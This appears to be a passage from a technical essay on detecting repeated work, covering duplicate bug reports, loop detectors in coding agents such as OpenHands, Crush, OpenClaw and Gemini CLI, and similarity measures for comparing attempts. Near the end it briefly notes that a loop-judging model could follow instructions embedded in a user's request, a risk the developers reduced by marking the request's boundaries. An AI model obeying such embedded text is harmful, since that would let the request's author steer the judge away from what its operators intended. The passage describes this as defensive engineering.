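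Duplicate bug reports may describe one failure in different words, or two different failures caused by the same fault. A program that processes language better can match the first kind, such as "highlight a large chunk" and "select multiple items". With the second kind, both descriptions may be clear and accurate and still give no sign of the connection, so the program needs other evidence. Zhang, Han and colleagues suggest looking at the code.

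### Letting a model judge the pairs

Using a language model to judge pairs of bug reports is practical if a faster method first removes most of the pairs. *Combining Retrieval and Classification* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Detecting Duplicates in Bug Tracking Systems with Artificial Intelligence* (Pikh, Senkivskyy and colleagues, 2026) both use this two-stage design, with a fast search to find candidates and a slower classifier to examine them.

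The best results come from Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, a benchmark in which coding agents look for bugs in whole software projects. To score the agents, they matched each reported bug with the bugs that maintainers later fixed. They first kept any pair that scored highly on at least one of six measures, including shared lines of code, similar descriptions and shared function names. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a language model, then read both reports and judged whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also resolve the other, which is close to the remedy criterion.

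They tested the matcher on 307 reports, which formed 17,177 pairs. Experts had confirmed 67 of the pairs as matches, about one in 256. The filter removed 97% of the pairs without losing a match. In each of five runs, the model then found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches and wrongly accepted at most one other pair. Precision averaged 98.8% and recall averaged 97.6%.

Because true matches were so rare, this is a hard test of false merges. The 48 duplicate reports in the Windows kernel study could not provide such a test. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of the non-matching pairs would have made about 171 false merges, and fewer than three in ten of its matches would have been right.

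The reports were unusually informative, though. Each one gave the location of the fault and the surrounding code, and the filter and the model used both pieces of information. A user who writes "Winter appointments print an hour late" does not know which line is wrong. The result shows that a model can reliably identify duplicates when the reports already contain a diagnosis, but it does not show how well the model would do on users' own descriptions.

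### Duplicates that nobody marked

Most of these scores treat the developers' links as ground truth. Few of the links seem to be wrong. Zhang, Han and colleagues checked 384 links from each of their two GitHub projects and found 3 errors in Kibana and 21 in VS Code. They didn't look for missing links, and they accept that developers sometimes forget to mark a duplicate.

The measured duplicate rate for a single project depends partly on how duplicates are counted. Duplicates make up 7% of the VS Code reports in Zhang, Han and colleagues' benchmark and 28% in Patil and colleagues' collection. The two datasets cover different years, and Zhang, Han and colleagues lost some duplicates because the original report was older than their three-year period.

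Missing links can make a method look better than it is. An unmarked duplicate is not among the *m* reports in the recall rate, so failing to match it does not lower the rate. Developers probably overlook a duplicate more often when its wording is unusual, so the missing cases are likely to be hard to match.

Missing links can also make a method look worse than it is, because the scorer counts a correct match as wrong. Redundant labels can have the same effect with crashes. In the invented example with 5% duplicates, 95 of the 135 flags were mistakes. If 16 of those 95 reports were really unmarked duplicates, 41% of the flags would be correct instead of 30%.

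Paina and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored the agents. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed during the study period. But a panel of language models examined a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% of the sample as real bugs.

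## Rules that catch exactly repeated steps in agents

A harness logs every tool call an agent makes and what each call returned, whereas a bug report rarely lists everything its author did. An overseer can therefore start by looking for steps where the agent repeated an earlier action exactly and got exactly the same result, which is a much simpler comparison than bug reports allow. This check combines the action and symptom criteria and needs no training data or judgement about causes.

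### The exact-repeat rule

A formal version of the rule comes from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*. Let *a*ₜ be the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ the observation it returned. A function κ canonicalizes the call by putting its arguments into a fixed order and evening out the spaces. The step's signature is the pair

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ),

and step *t* is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step *i*. Two calls need to match only after canonicalization, but the observations must match byte for byte.

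A program that applies the rule only has to remember the signatures it has seen:

```
seen = empty set
for each step in the trajectory:
    call = canonicalize(step.tool, step.arguments)
    signature = (call, step.observation)
    if signature is in seen:
        flag the step as a repeat
    add signature to seen
```

Chen and colleagues mostly tested agents on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems that an agent solves by calling small tools. In one task, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The trace below is adapted from this run, with shortened names, the arguments reversed in one call, and a final search added.

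| Step | Call | Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find(row=3, col=0)` | 3,0 | New |
| 2 | `find(col=0, row=3)` | 3,0 | Repeat of step 1 |
| 3 | `mark(row=3, col=0)` | done | New |
| 4 | `find(row=3, col=0)` | 3,1 | New |

Step 2 counts as a repeat despite the reordered arguments. Step 4 makes the same call as step 1, but it counts as new because marking the server changed the answer.

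Chen and colleagues also tried stricter and looser versions of the rule when they collected repeats as training examples. Comparing the calls as raw text produced 1% fewer examples, and accepting observations that were at least 90% alike produced 9% more. Small differences probably matter more for coding agents. A test runner often prints how long the tests took, so the same failure might appear as "1 failed in 0.41s" on one run and "1 failed in 0.43s" on the next.

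### How often agents repeat a step

The loop rate is the share of runs that contain at least one repeat. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, it was 29.0% when the model could see its full history. It rose to 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps each time the history passed 4,096 tokens. Lowering the limit to 2,048 tokens, which triggered summaries earlier, raised it to 64.7%. Most of the increase came from repeating calls that the summary had replaced, since only 25.2% of the runs with summaries repeated a call whose original text was still in the history.

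| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

The rate rose for every model except Llama. The Gemini figures understate the effect because many Gemini runs ended before the harness summarized anything. On the 139 tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro ran long enough for a summary, its rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%.

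These rates count a run with one repeat the same as a run with twenty. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 repeats, out of a maximum of 30 turns.

Chen and colleagues then compared the failure rates of runs with and without a repeat. All of these runs used summaries.

| Model | Runs | Failed, with a repeat | Failed, without a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,500 | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 70.8% | 47.7% |
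| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 300 | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 300 | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 300 | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 47.6% | 11.7% |

All six models failed more often in runs with a repeat. A repeat is less useful for predicting failure in Qwen3-8B, which failed two thirds of its tasks even without one, than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failure rate was four times as high in runs with a repeat.

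### Why a repeat need not cause the failure

These figures don't show that repeating a step makes a run fail. Long runs offer more chances to repeat something, and a hard task is likely to produce both a long run and a failure. In Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries, repeats made up 4.1% of the first five steps but 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern even with its full history. Its loop rate was 33.1% on the 139 longer tasks and works out to about 11% on the other 161.

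An agent may also repeat itself because it has run out of ideas, in which case the repeat is a sign of trouble and preventing it would not help much. When Chen and colleagues had the harness refuse repeated calls, the share of runs that carried out a repeat fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. The agent still used up turns proposing the refused calls, so the experiment doesn't rule out that wasted turns do some harm.

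Other kinds of repetition also make a simple causal explanation less likely. Chen and colleagues calculated odds ratios for Qwen3-8B with its full history, comparing the odds of failure (failures per success) in runs with and without a certain kind of step.

| Kind of step | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|
| Same call, same observation (exact repeat) | 1.62 |
| Same call, different observation | 2.00 |
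| Near-duplicate call | 0.68 |

Repeated calls that returned something new were more strongly associated with failure than exact repeats, although the difference may be due to chance. We would expect the opposite if exact repeats led to failure because they bring no new information. Near-duplicates use the same tool with different arguments, and either return an identical observation or change the arguments only slightly. They occurred in 76% of all runs and were more common in successful ones, so a rule that flagged them would flag most runs, and successful runs more often than failed ones.

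A repeat can still help an overseer predict failure even if it doesn't cause the failure, but many successful runs also contain one. The published rates for three of the Gemini models imply that a repeat occurred in 54 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 228 successful runs, 42 of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 164 and 77 of Gemini 3.1 Flash's 185. Stopping every run at its first repeat would have lost between 24% and 42% of each model's successes.

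### Detectors in use

The detectors built into working agents wait for more than one repeat. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, checks the history since the user's last message for five patterns:

1. The same call returns the same observation four times.
2. The same call ends in an error three times.
3. The agent sends three messages in a row without making progress or hearing from the user.
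4. Two different pairs of call and observation alternate for six cycles.
5. The run keeps producing errors about the model's input limit.

OpenHands ignores identification numbers and performance figures when it compares two calls, but it includes the thought the model wrote with each call. An agent that gives a slightly different reason each time it runs the same command could therefore avoid matching the first pattern. Observations once posed a similar problem. In *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, a 2024 change to this detector, a developer suggested ignoring the number attached to each command's output, and a colleague agreed that only the content should matter.

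OpenCode, another coding agent, has a simpler rule for what it calls a "doom loop". Three calls in a row to the same tool with identical arguments trigger the rule, whatever the calls return. A setting determines whether OpenCode then asks the user for approval, allows the call or refuses it.

The coding agent Crush hashes each step's tool names, inputs and outputs in *loop_detection.go*, much as a stack-hashing tool hashes a crash's stack trace. It reports a loop if any hash occurs more than five times in the last ten steps. The repeats don't have to be consecutive, but Crush hashes the inputs as raw text, so changing the order of the arguments produces a different hash.

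OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, offers a detector that counts how many times in a row an agent calls each tool with the same inputs. Calling the tool with different inputs resets its count, but calling other tools in between doesn't. Developers can choose which inputs to compare, for example to ignore a timestamp that changes with every call.

The personal agent OpenClaw replaced its detector with a much simpler one during 2026. Its *Tool-loop detection* page described the old design in July and now describes the new one.

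| Detector | What it compares | Repeats needed | Where it looks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Call, thought and observation | 4, or 3 if the call fails | In a row | Can halt the run |
| OpenCode | Tool and arguments | 3 | In a row | Asks the user, continues or refuses |
| Crush | Tool, arguments and observation | 6 | Last 10 steps | Reports a loop |
| OpenRouter | Tool and chosen inputs | Set by the developer | Each tool's own calls | Records, blocks, stops or switches to a stronger model for one turn |
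| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Tool and arguments to warn, cleaned results as well to block | 10 to warn, 20 to block | Last 30 calls | Warns, then blocks |
| OpenClaw, current | Tool and arguments | 3 to warn, 20 to stop | In a row | Adds a note, then ends the turn |

"Repeats needed" counts every occurrence, including the first.

Small differences between these rules determine which loops they catch. Suppose an agent alternates between reading a file and running the tests, and nothing changes. OpenHands eventually detects the alternation. OpenCode doesn't, because the same call never occurs twice in a row. Crush also misses it, because each signature appears exactly five times in any ten steps, one fewer than Crush needs to detect a loop. If the agent cycles through three steps instead of two, all three detectors miss the loop.

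Detectors can also miss loops in which the model requests several calls in one reply. CLFutureX, a programmer who proposed a change to OpenHands in November 2025, pointed out that the OpenHands detector can have this problem because it expects one observation after each call. Crush avoids it by hashing all the calls in a step together. OpenRouter counts five identical calls in one turn as a single call because the model had not seen the results when it made them.

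An OpenHands maintainer replied that the rules and their thresholds came purely from experience, which means nobody had set them by measuring how many good runs each threshold would interrupt. The maintainer also said that the best models "hardly get stuck anymore". Chen and colleagues' figures don't necessarily contradict this. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated a step in 21.3% of its runs with full history, but that figure includes any run with at least one repeat, whereas OpenHands needs four in a row.

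### What OpenClaw stopped comparing

To decide whether two shell commands had the same result, OpenClaw's earlier detector compared their status, exit code, output and whether they had timed out. It ignored details such as duration and process number. For sent messages, it removed the message number and time before comparing results. It warned the agent after ten identical calls, and blocked further calls after twenty only if the results were identical too. A separate check looked for two alternating calls.

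The current detector compares each call's tool name and canonicalized arguments with those of the previous call. It does not use the results. At the third identical call in a row, it adds an instruction for the model to change its approach. At the twentieth, it ends the turn. Any different call resets the count.

Each design misses loops that the other catches, as three invented cases show:

| What the agent does | Earlier detector | Current detector |
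|---|---|---|
| Reruns a failing test whose output includes its running time | Warns at the 10th call but doesn't block | Warns at the 3rd, stops at the 20th |
| Reruns a command to follow a long job, and sees new figures each time | Warns at the 10th call but doesn't block | Warns at the 3rd, stops at the 20th |
| Alternates between two calls that always return the same results | Can warn and then block | Does nothing |

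In the first case, the earlier detector removes the duration that the harness recorded but not the one printed in the output, so the results look different. Ignoring results avoids this false split. In the second case, the results really are different, and the current detector makes a false merge. OpenClaw reduces this risk by exempting tools for waiting or checking on something, but an agent can also wait or check with an ordinary shell command. Repeated calls that return new results are not rare. About 30% of repeated calls in Chen and colleagues' runs with summaries did so, though not all of those calls were consecutive.

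The third case is the most serious loss, because the current detector never stops the alternating agent. However, the earlier detector was off by default, except for one guard that was already present in OpenClaw version 2026.5.7. After the harness summarized an overfull history, this guard watched the next few calls and aborted the run if three had the same tool, arguments and result. For a user who never changed the settings, the current detector probably catches more loops than the earlier one, and it gives the first warning seven calls sooner.

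### The rules applied to the clinic

Written out as separate steps, including the restorations between attempts, the clinic agent's run looks like this:

| Step | Attempt | Call | Observation | Exact repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Subtract an hour in the formatter | File updated | No |
| 2 | 1 | Run the tests | Expected 09:00, got 08:00 | No |
| 3 | | Restore the code | Code restored | No |
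| 4 | 2 | Subtract an hour in `seasonal_shift` | File updated | No |
| 5 | 2 | Run the tests | Appointment outside opening hours | No |
| 6 | | Restore the code | Code restored | Yes, of step 3 |
| 7 | 3 | Use each record's time-zone rules | File updated | No |
| 8 | 3 | Run the tests | Expected 09:00, got 08:00 | Yes, of step 2 |
| 9 | | Restore the code | Code restored | Yes, of step 3 |
| 10 | 4 | Use each record's time-zone rules | File updated | Yes, of step 7 |
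| 11 | 4 | Run the tests | All tests passed | No |

The exact-repeat rule misses attempt 2, the only one that repeated an earlier mistake, because both its edit and its error message are new.

The rule flags four other steps, but none shows that the agent is stuck. Restoring the code is routine. Step 8 matches step 2 even though the tests ran on different code. An overseer could prevent this false merge by adding the state of the code to the signature. Step 10 repeats step 7, but the time-zone data is available again by then, so stopping the agent there would block the working fix.

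OpenHands, OpenCode, Crush and OpenClaw's current detector would not trigger at any point in this run. The agent never makes the same call twice in a row, and the most frequent signature, restoring the code, occurs only three times. Their higher thresholds allow attempt 4 to go ahead, but they would also let the agent continue in a much worse case. If nobody had restored the time-zone data, the agent could have kept repeating attempt 3 exactly. Each round would be an edit, a test run and a restoration, which is the three-step cycle that these detectors miss. An attempt usually takes several steps, so a rule that looks for one step repeated in a row can miss an exactly repeated attempt.

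### Code that never ends the run

An agent can also fail to stop because of a fault in the program around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this an infinite agentic loop. The code keeps calling a model, a tool or another agent and has no effective limit on the number of calls.

The LiteRAG project, for example, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can read the answer, discarding the error each time. Nothing limits the number of retries or the time they take, so the program relies on the model eventually producing a readable plan.

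Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-Scan, that looks for such faults by reading an agent's source code without running it:

1. It records the parts of the program that matter, such as model calls, tool calls, retries, limits and places where the history grows.
2. It connects them in a graph that shows which part can lead to which. This includes connections that an agent framework makes behind the scenes.
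3. It searches the graph for cycles that can repeatedly reach an expensive call or keep adding to the history.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A cap on one agent's turns, for instance, doesn't help if the surrounding code can keep restarting that agent.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, then removes candidates that look harmless.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The first four steps found 340 candidates, and the language model reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects.

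| Fault | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 |
| Other calls or handovers between agents | 5 |

The six mistaken reports all involved a real cycle with a limit that the tool had failed to recognise, such as a step counter outside the loop. The tool also missed at least seven faults, which the researchers found by checking 239 places flagged only by two simpler methods. The 47 projects are under 1% of the total, but the true share may be higher.

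An agent can repeat itself even when the program limits how long it runs, and a program without a limit can keep running without any exact repeat. All the CodeGym runs ended within 30 turns, yet more than half of Qwen3-8B's runs with summaries contained a repeat. Hou and colleagues found an example of the second case in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again. This loop involves no tool calls, so a rule that compares tool calls cannot detect it.

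A cap on turns would end the NVIDIA assistant's loop, but a repeating agent could still waste every turn up to the cap. A repeat detector doesn't necessarily end the run. OpenRouter warns developers that if they only block repeated calls without stopping the run, a model can keep proposing the blocked call forever unless another limit applies.

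## Recognising the same approach when the words or code differ

The exact-repeat rule missed attempt 2, which repeated attempt 1's mistake in a different function and crashed with a new message. To catch it, an overseer needs a comparison that can match attempts even when their wording and code differ. The overseer could compare the agent's words, the files it changed or the changed program's behaviour, or ask a second model to read both attempts. The clinic example provides a small test of each comparison, which should match attempts 1 and 2 because they share an idea, but not attempts 1 and 3.

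### Overlapping words

Jaccard similarity measures how far two sets overlap. It divides the number of items in both sets by the number of items in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. For two pieces of text, the items can be the distinct words. Suppose the clinic's agent wrote these thoughts before its first three edits:

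| Attempt | Thought |
|---|---|
| 1 | The January time prints an hour late, so I will edit the formatter to subtract an hour. |
| 2 | Appointments come out too late; shifting everything back sixty minutes should work. |
| 3 | The January time prints an hour late, so I will edit the formatter to use zone rules. |

Thoughts 1 and 3 contain 14 and 16 distinct words and share 13 of them. They contain 17 distinct words between them, so their similarity is 13 ÷ 17 = 0.76. Thoughts 1 and 2 share only "late" out of 25 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.04. An overseer who treats any score above 0.75 as a repeat would count thoughts 1 and 3 as the same idea, although they are different, and would miss that thought 2 repeats thought 1. The scores would change if the same ideas were worded differently.

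The measure also ignores word order. "The fault is in the list, not the email" and "The fault is in the email, not the list" use the same words, so they score 1 despite giving opposite diagnoses. Similarly, two scripts can share nearly every line but differ in the one number that matters.

Several government AI institutes used Jaccard similarity in a joint exercise on testing agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Two unnamed models, E and F, tried to solve security puzzles whose answer was a hidden piece of text. The puzzles came from two sets, Intercode and the harder Cybench. The testers called a run's reasoning stagnant if two consecutive pieces of it overlapped by more than 75%.

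| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Runs with the same call three or more turns in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Failed Cybench runs that used up their tokens | about 81% | 19% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Success rate on Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success rate on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |

When it failed, Model E tended to restate its plan until it ran out of tokens, while Model F more often quit. Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly raised its success rate. But Model E solved more puzzles than Model F, even though its reasoning stagnated in 15 times as many runs, so a high stagnation rate is a poor guide to which model is more capable. The rate may partly reflect a writing habit, because a model that opens every step with the same summary can pass the 75% mark even while its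 plan changes.

In the exercise's example of stagnation, the agent wrote twice in a row that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. The messages overlapped, but the agent was trying to stop rather than trying the same solution again.

Different text is also poor evidence of different ideas. Seah and colleagues used the number of distinct tool messages as a rough measure of how many approaches an agent tried. When they raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E produced about 142% more distinct messages, but its average score fell by about 39%. Many of the extra messages were probably variations or mistakes rather than new approaches.

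ToolPulse, presented in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026), compares steps without relying on the wording of the agent's thoughts. It records the length of each thought, the tool and its arguments, the length of the observation, how long the tool took, and whether it failed. It then divides the most recent steps into three equal stretches and flags "strategic fixation" if all three resemble one another.

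ToolPulse raised 1,841 of these alarms in 570 of 1,080 runs of a bug-fixing agent. A language model read the steps around each alarm and judged 1,134 alarms valid (62%) and 700 invalid (38%). An agent that reads six files in a row takes six similar steps, whether it is lost or being thorough.

Yang and colleagues first compared only the order of tool names, which could not separate sensible iteration from an unproductive loop. They then replaced the names with functions, such as "search", "edit" and "failed test", and raised an alarm when the same sequence of functions occurred three times in a row. The judge accepted 29 of the 48 alarms. If an agent edits the code, fails a test and restores the code three times, this rule raises an alarm whether the agent tried one idea or three.

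### The place of the change

An overseer can also compare the files each attempt changed instead of the text. If one attempt changes only the formatter's file and another changes that file and a settings file, the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of files is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *SWE-Trail* while developing a method for collecting agent runs for training. They had one model attempt each of 300 software issues five times, without access to its other attempts. They also compared the order of the agents' actions, counting two actions as equal if they had the same type and target. This second score is twice the number of matching actions divided by the total number of actions in both runs, so two runs of 40 actions with 20 matches score 0.5.

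| Outcome of the five attempts | Issues | Overlap in changed files | Similarity of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 37 | 0.918 | 0.605 |
| Some succeeded | 51 | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| None succeeded | 212 | 0.841 | 0.503 |

On the issues that no attempt solved, the agents kept returning to the same files but took fairly different routes. In 93 of the 198 such issues with a file score, every attempt that produced a patch changed exactly the same files. (The other 14 issues had too few patches to compare.)

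The overlap was highest on the issues where all five attempts succeeded, presumably because the agents had correctly found the file with the bug. High overlap among failed attempts therefore doesn't show that they were repeats, since an agent may be stuck or may be looking in the right place. Li and colleagues say that the overlap does not explain why the attempts failed.

Their other analysis is another reason not to assume that attempts with the same target use the same idea. For 43 issues with mixed results, a language model compared a successful attempt with the most similar failed attempt and looked for the first important difference. It found such a difference in 40 of the pairs. In 25 of those, the attempts differed in how the agent wrote the fix, in 12 in how it checked its work, and in only 3 in how it diagnosed the problem. An overseer who ruled out a file, or even a diagnosis,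 after one failure could therefore have ruled out repairs that worked.

That breakdown is uncertain. Li and colleagues chose pairs that were already alike, which favours small differences over large ones. When a second model repeated the analysis, both models assigned the same type in only 26 of the 43 cases where each had found a difference.

In the clinic example, suppose attempts 1 and 3 both change the formatter's file and attempt 2 puts its helper in another file. Attempts 1 and 3 then score 1, and attempts 1 and 2 score 0, so comparing files gives the same two wrong results as comparing words. If the whole program were in one file, every pair would score 1. Comparing functions instead of files would not help either, because attempts 1 and 3 both change the formatter.

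Failed attempts can share behaviour as well as files. On one issue in the *SWE-Trail* experiments, every failed run edited the code and then kept reading without running any tests. This shared behaviour is a better clue to why the runs failed than a shared file, and it would apply whichever file they had edited.

### What the changed program does

Two patches that look different may change the program in the same way. An overseer can check by running both patched programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. The table shows the time each version of the clinic's program calculates for its two test appointments, before the opening-hours check.

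| Version | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 09:00 | 09:00 |
| Original program | 10:00 | 09:00 |
| Attempt 1 | 09:00 | 08:00 |
| Attempt 2 | 09:00 | 08:00 |
| Attempt 3, without time-zone data | 08:00 | 07:00 |
| Attempt 4, with time-zone data | 09:00 | 09:00 |

Attempts 1 and 2 match on both appointments, and attempt 3 differs from them on both. This comparison gives the right answer for the clinic example, while comparing words and files gave the wrong one.

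The comparison works only because the table shows the calculated times rather than the final output. Attempt 1 prints a list with a wrong time in it, while attempt 2 halts at the opening-hours check, so the two attempts would look different if the overseer compared their final outputs. The overseer therefore has to know which intermediate result to compare.

The machine also affects the outcome, since attempts 3 and 4 use the same patch but give different results. To compare patches, an overseer should therefore rerun the old one on the current machine. Here, the rerun would also show that attempt 3's patch now works.

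#### Why no general check exists

Two inputs are not many. One patch might switch between summer and winter time at the start of a month, and another on the exact dates when the clocks change. Both give 09:00 for the January and July appointments, but they disagree in the last days of March or October. Ideally, the overseer would have a program that could tell whether any two programs give the same output for every input. No such program can exist, because it could also be used to work out whether any program ever finishes:

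1. Take any program M and an input for it.
2. Write a program P that runs M on that input, discards M's output and then prints 1.
3. Write a program Q that prints 1 immediately.
4. P and Q always give the same output if M finishes. If M runs forever, P never prints anything, so they differ.

A perfect comparison of P and Q would therefore show whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

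The proof still allows answers in particular cases. The clinic, for example, could try all 8,760 hours of an ordinary year. Most programs have far too many possible inputs for that, so an overseer has to test a sample, and two programs that agree on the sample may still differ on other inputs.

A single difference in output on the same input proves that two programs are not equivalent, but they may still use the same idea. If the agent changed attempt 1 to subtract two hours instead of one, every printed time would change, but the patch would still assume a constant offset.

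#### Failing the same tests

Test results are the most convenient evidence of behaviour, since the harness has usually recorded them already. But two attempts that fail the same test may have little else in common, because a failure shows only that an output was wrong, and an output can be wrong in many ways. The clinic's test fails on the original program and on attempts 1, 2 and 3, and it would also fail on a patch that deleted the formatter.

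The agent's task weakens this evidence further. If someone asks an agent to make one failing test pass, every unsuccessful attempt leaves that test failing, so the shared failure mostly reflects the task. A suite of 200 tests adds little evidence if the other 199 pass before and after every patch.

The wrong outputs are more informative, provided the overseer also records which input produced each one. Otherwise attempts 1 and 3 look like the same result, because their messages are identical even though one is about July and the other about January.

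#### Comparing the steps in between

Programs whose outputs always match can still use different approaches. Quicksort and bubble sort both return a sorted list, but they rearrange the items differently. BehaveSim, a method by Zhang and Lu, runs two programs and lines up their intermediate states. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compares BehaveSim's published scores with those of code embeddings, which place programs with similar code close together. A good method should score the pairs in the first column high and those in the second column low.

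| Method | Different code, same behaviour (6 pairs) | Different behaviour, same results (17 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| General code embedding | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Same embedding, trained on judged pairs | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BehaveSim | 1.00 | 0.46 |

BehaveSim separates the two kinds of pair best. The general embedding hardly separates them, so an overseer who relied on it would treat quicksort and bubble sort as nearly the same.

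The test is small, and Zhang and Lu chose the pairs by hand to illustrate the distinctions their method draws. Jangra and Muresan also point out that the method needs intermediate steps it can trace, which many programming problems don't offer. It would probably work poorly on patches to a large program too, because nearly all the steps come from code that neither patch touched. Two unrelated patches could look almost identical unless the comparison focused on the code they changed.

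### A second model as judge

A language model can read both attempts and judge whether they use the same idea. It can consider the thoughts, patches and results together, and recognise that "sixty minutes" and "an hour" mean the same thing.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, built such a test into AgentScope, a tool that diagnoses failed agent runs. AgentScope first summarises each step, recording its purpose, the action, the reasoning and the outcome. The loop test then takes two neighbouring stretches of *k* steps each,

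A = (nₜ₋ₖ, …, nₜ₋₁) and B = (nₜ, …, nₜ₊ₖ₋₁),

and asks a model whether B repeats A in meaning without observable progress. With *k* = 3, A could be the clinic's first edit, test and restoration, and B the second.

A correct judge would see that both edits subtract the same hour. It is less clear whether the judge should report a loop, because attempt 2 also revealed the opening-hours check. The test combines repetition and progress in one question, so a "no" could mean that the idea was new or that an old idea had produced new information.

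To measure AgentScope's accuracy, Bi and colleagues inserted failures into successful runs, which gave 303 failed runs with known causes. AgentScope identified the exact step of the failure in 28% to 35% of them, depending on the model and on whether it was given the task's solution. Its answers included the right type of failure, out of ten types, in 42% to 46% of runs. A model that read the whole run at once identified the step in only 2% to 4% of runs and the type in 18% to 21%.

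These figures are averages over all ten types, so the result for loops alone could be much better or much worse. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and today's models may do better.

The loop test was also AgentScope's slowest check, at about 85 seconds per run. The tool compares stretches in pairs, so doubling the number of candidate stretches roughly quadruples the calls to the model.

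#### False alarms in Gemini CLI

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, also uses a model to detect loops. A simple rule first catches identical tool calls, and the model then checks for less obvious repetition. In early 2026 the model raised false alarms when users asked for the same kind of change in many files, such as adding a header to each one. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced these alarms to four causes and changed each one.

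| Cause | Change |
|---|---|
| The judge saw only recent turns, not what the user had asked for | The judge now receives the user's original request |
| The instructions were vague and made an exception only for gradual edits to one file | The new instructions also make an exception for work across files |
| Nothing told the judge to compare arguments, so calls on different files looked alike | The judge must compare file paths, line numbers and content |
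| Checks began after 30 turns and by default came every 3 turns | Checks begin after 40 turns and by default come every 10 |

The first change matters most for telling a stuck agent from one doing repetitive work. Twenty similar edits are a bad sign if the user asked for one fix, but they are right if the user asked for twenty headers. A judge that sees only the edits can't distinguish the two cases.

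Checking less often gives the judge fewer chances to be wrong, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. A loop that begins at turn 5 can now continue until turn 40 before the model checks it. The change passed 51 automated tests, but these test the code around the judge, not the accuracy of its verdicts.

Passing the user's request to the judge also carries a risk, because the judge could follow text in the request as an instruction. After an automated review flagged this, the developers clearly marked where the request begins and ends.

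A judge can also miss evidence that was never recorded. If the clinic's colleague restored the time-zone data outside the agent's run, the judge would see the same edit followed by the same test and would reasonably call attempt 4 a repeat.

### How well judges agree with people

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled about 14,000 pairs of trajectory parts by hand. They called a thought redundant if it repeated the previous one without new insight, even in different words. For example, "The bug seems to happen in function A" is redundant after "The bug is in function A". They also counted an action as repeated if it had the same meaning. The table gives the share of consecutive pairs with each label.

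| Agent | Redundant thoughts, successful runs | Redundant thoughts, failed runs | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Repeated actions were more common in failed runs for all three agents, though each agent had only about ten successful runs. In OpenHands, redundant thoughts did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. In RepairAgent, they were often generic remarks that the previous fix had failed and the agent needed a new one. The agent could write that before trying a completely new fix, so a redundant thought does not necessarily mean a repeated approach.

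These labels cover only neighbouring steps and group exact repetition with reworded repetition, so they can't show how reliably people recognise the same approach in two whole attempts.

A study that Jangra and Muresan cite suggests that people find this hard. It asked annotators whether two programs used the same algorithm and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

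κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

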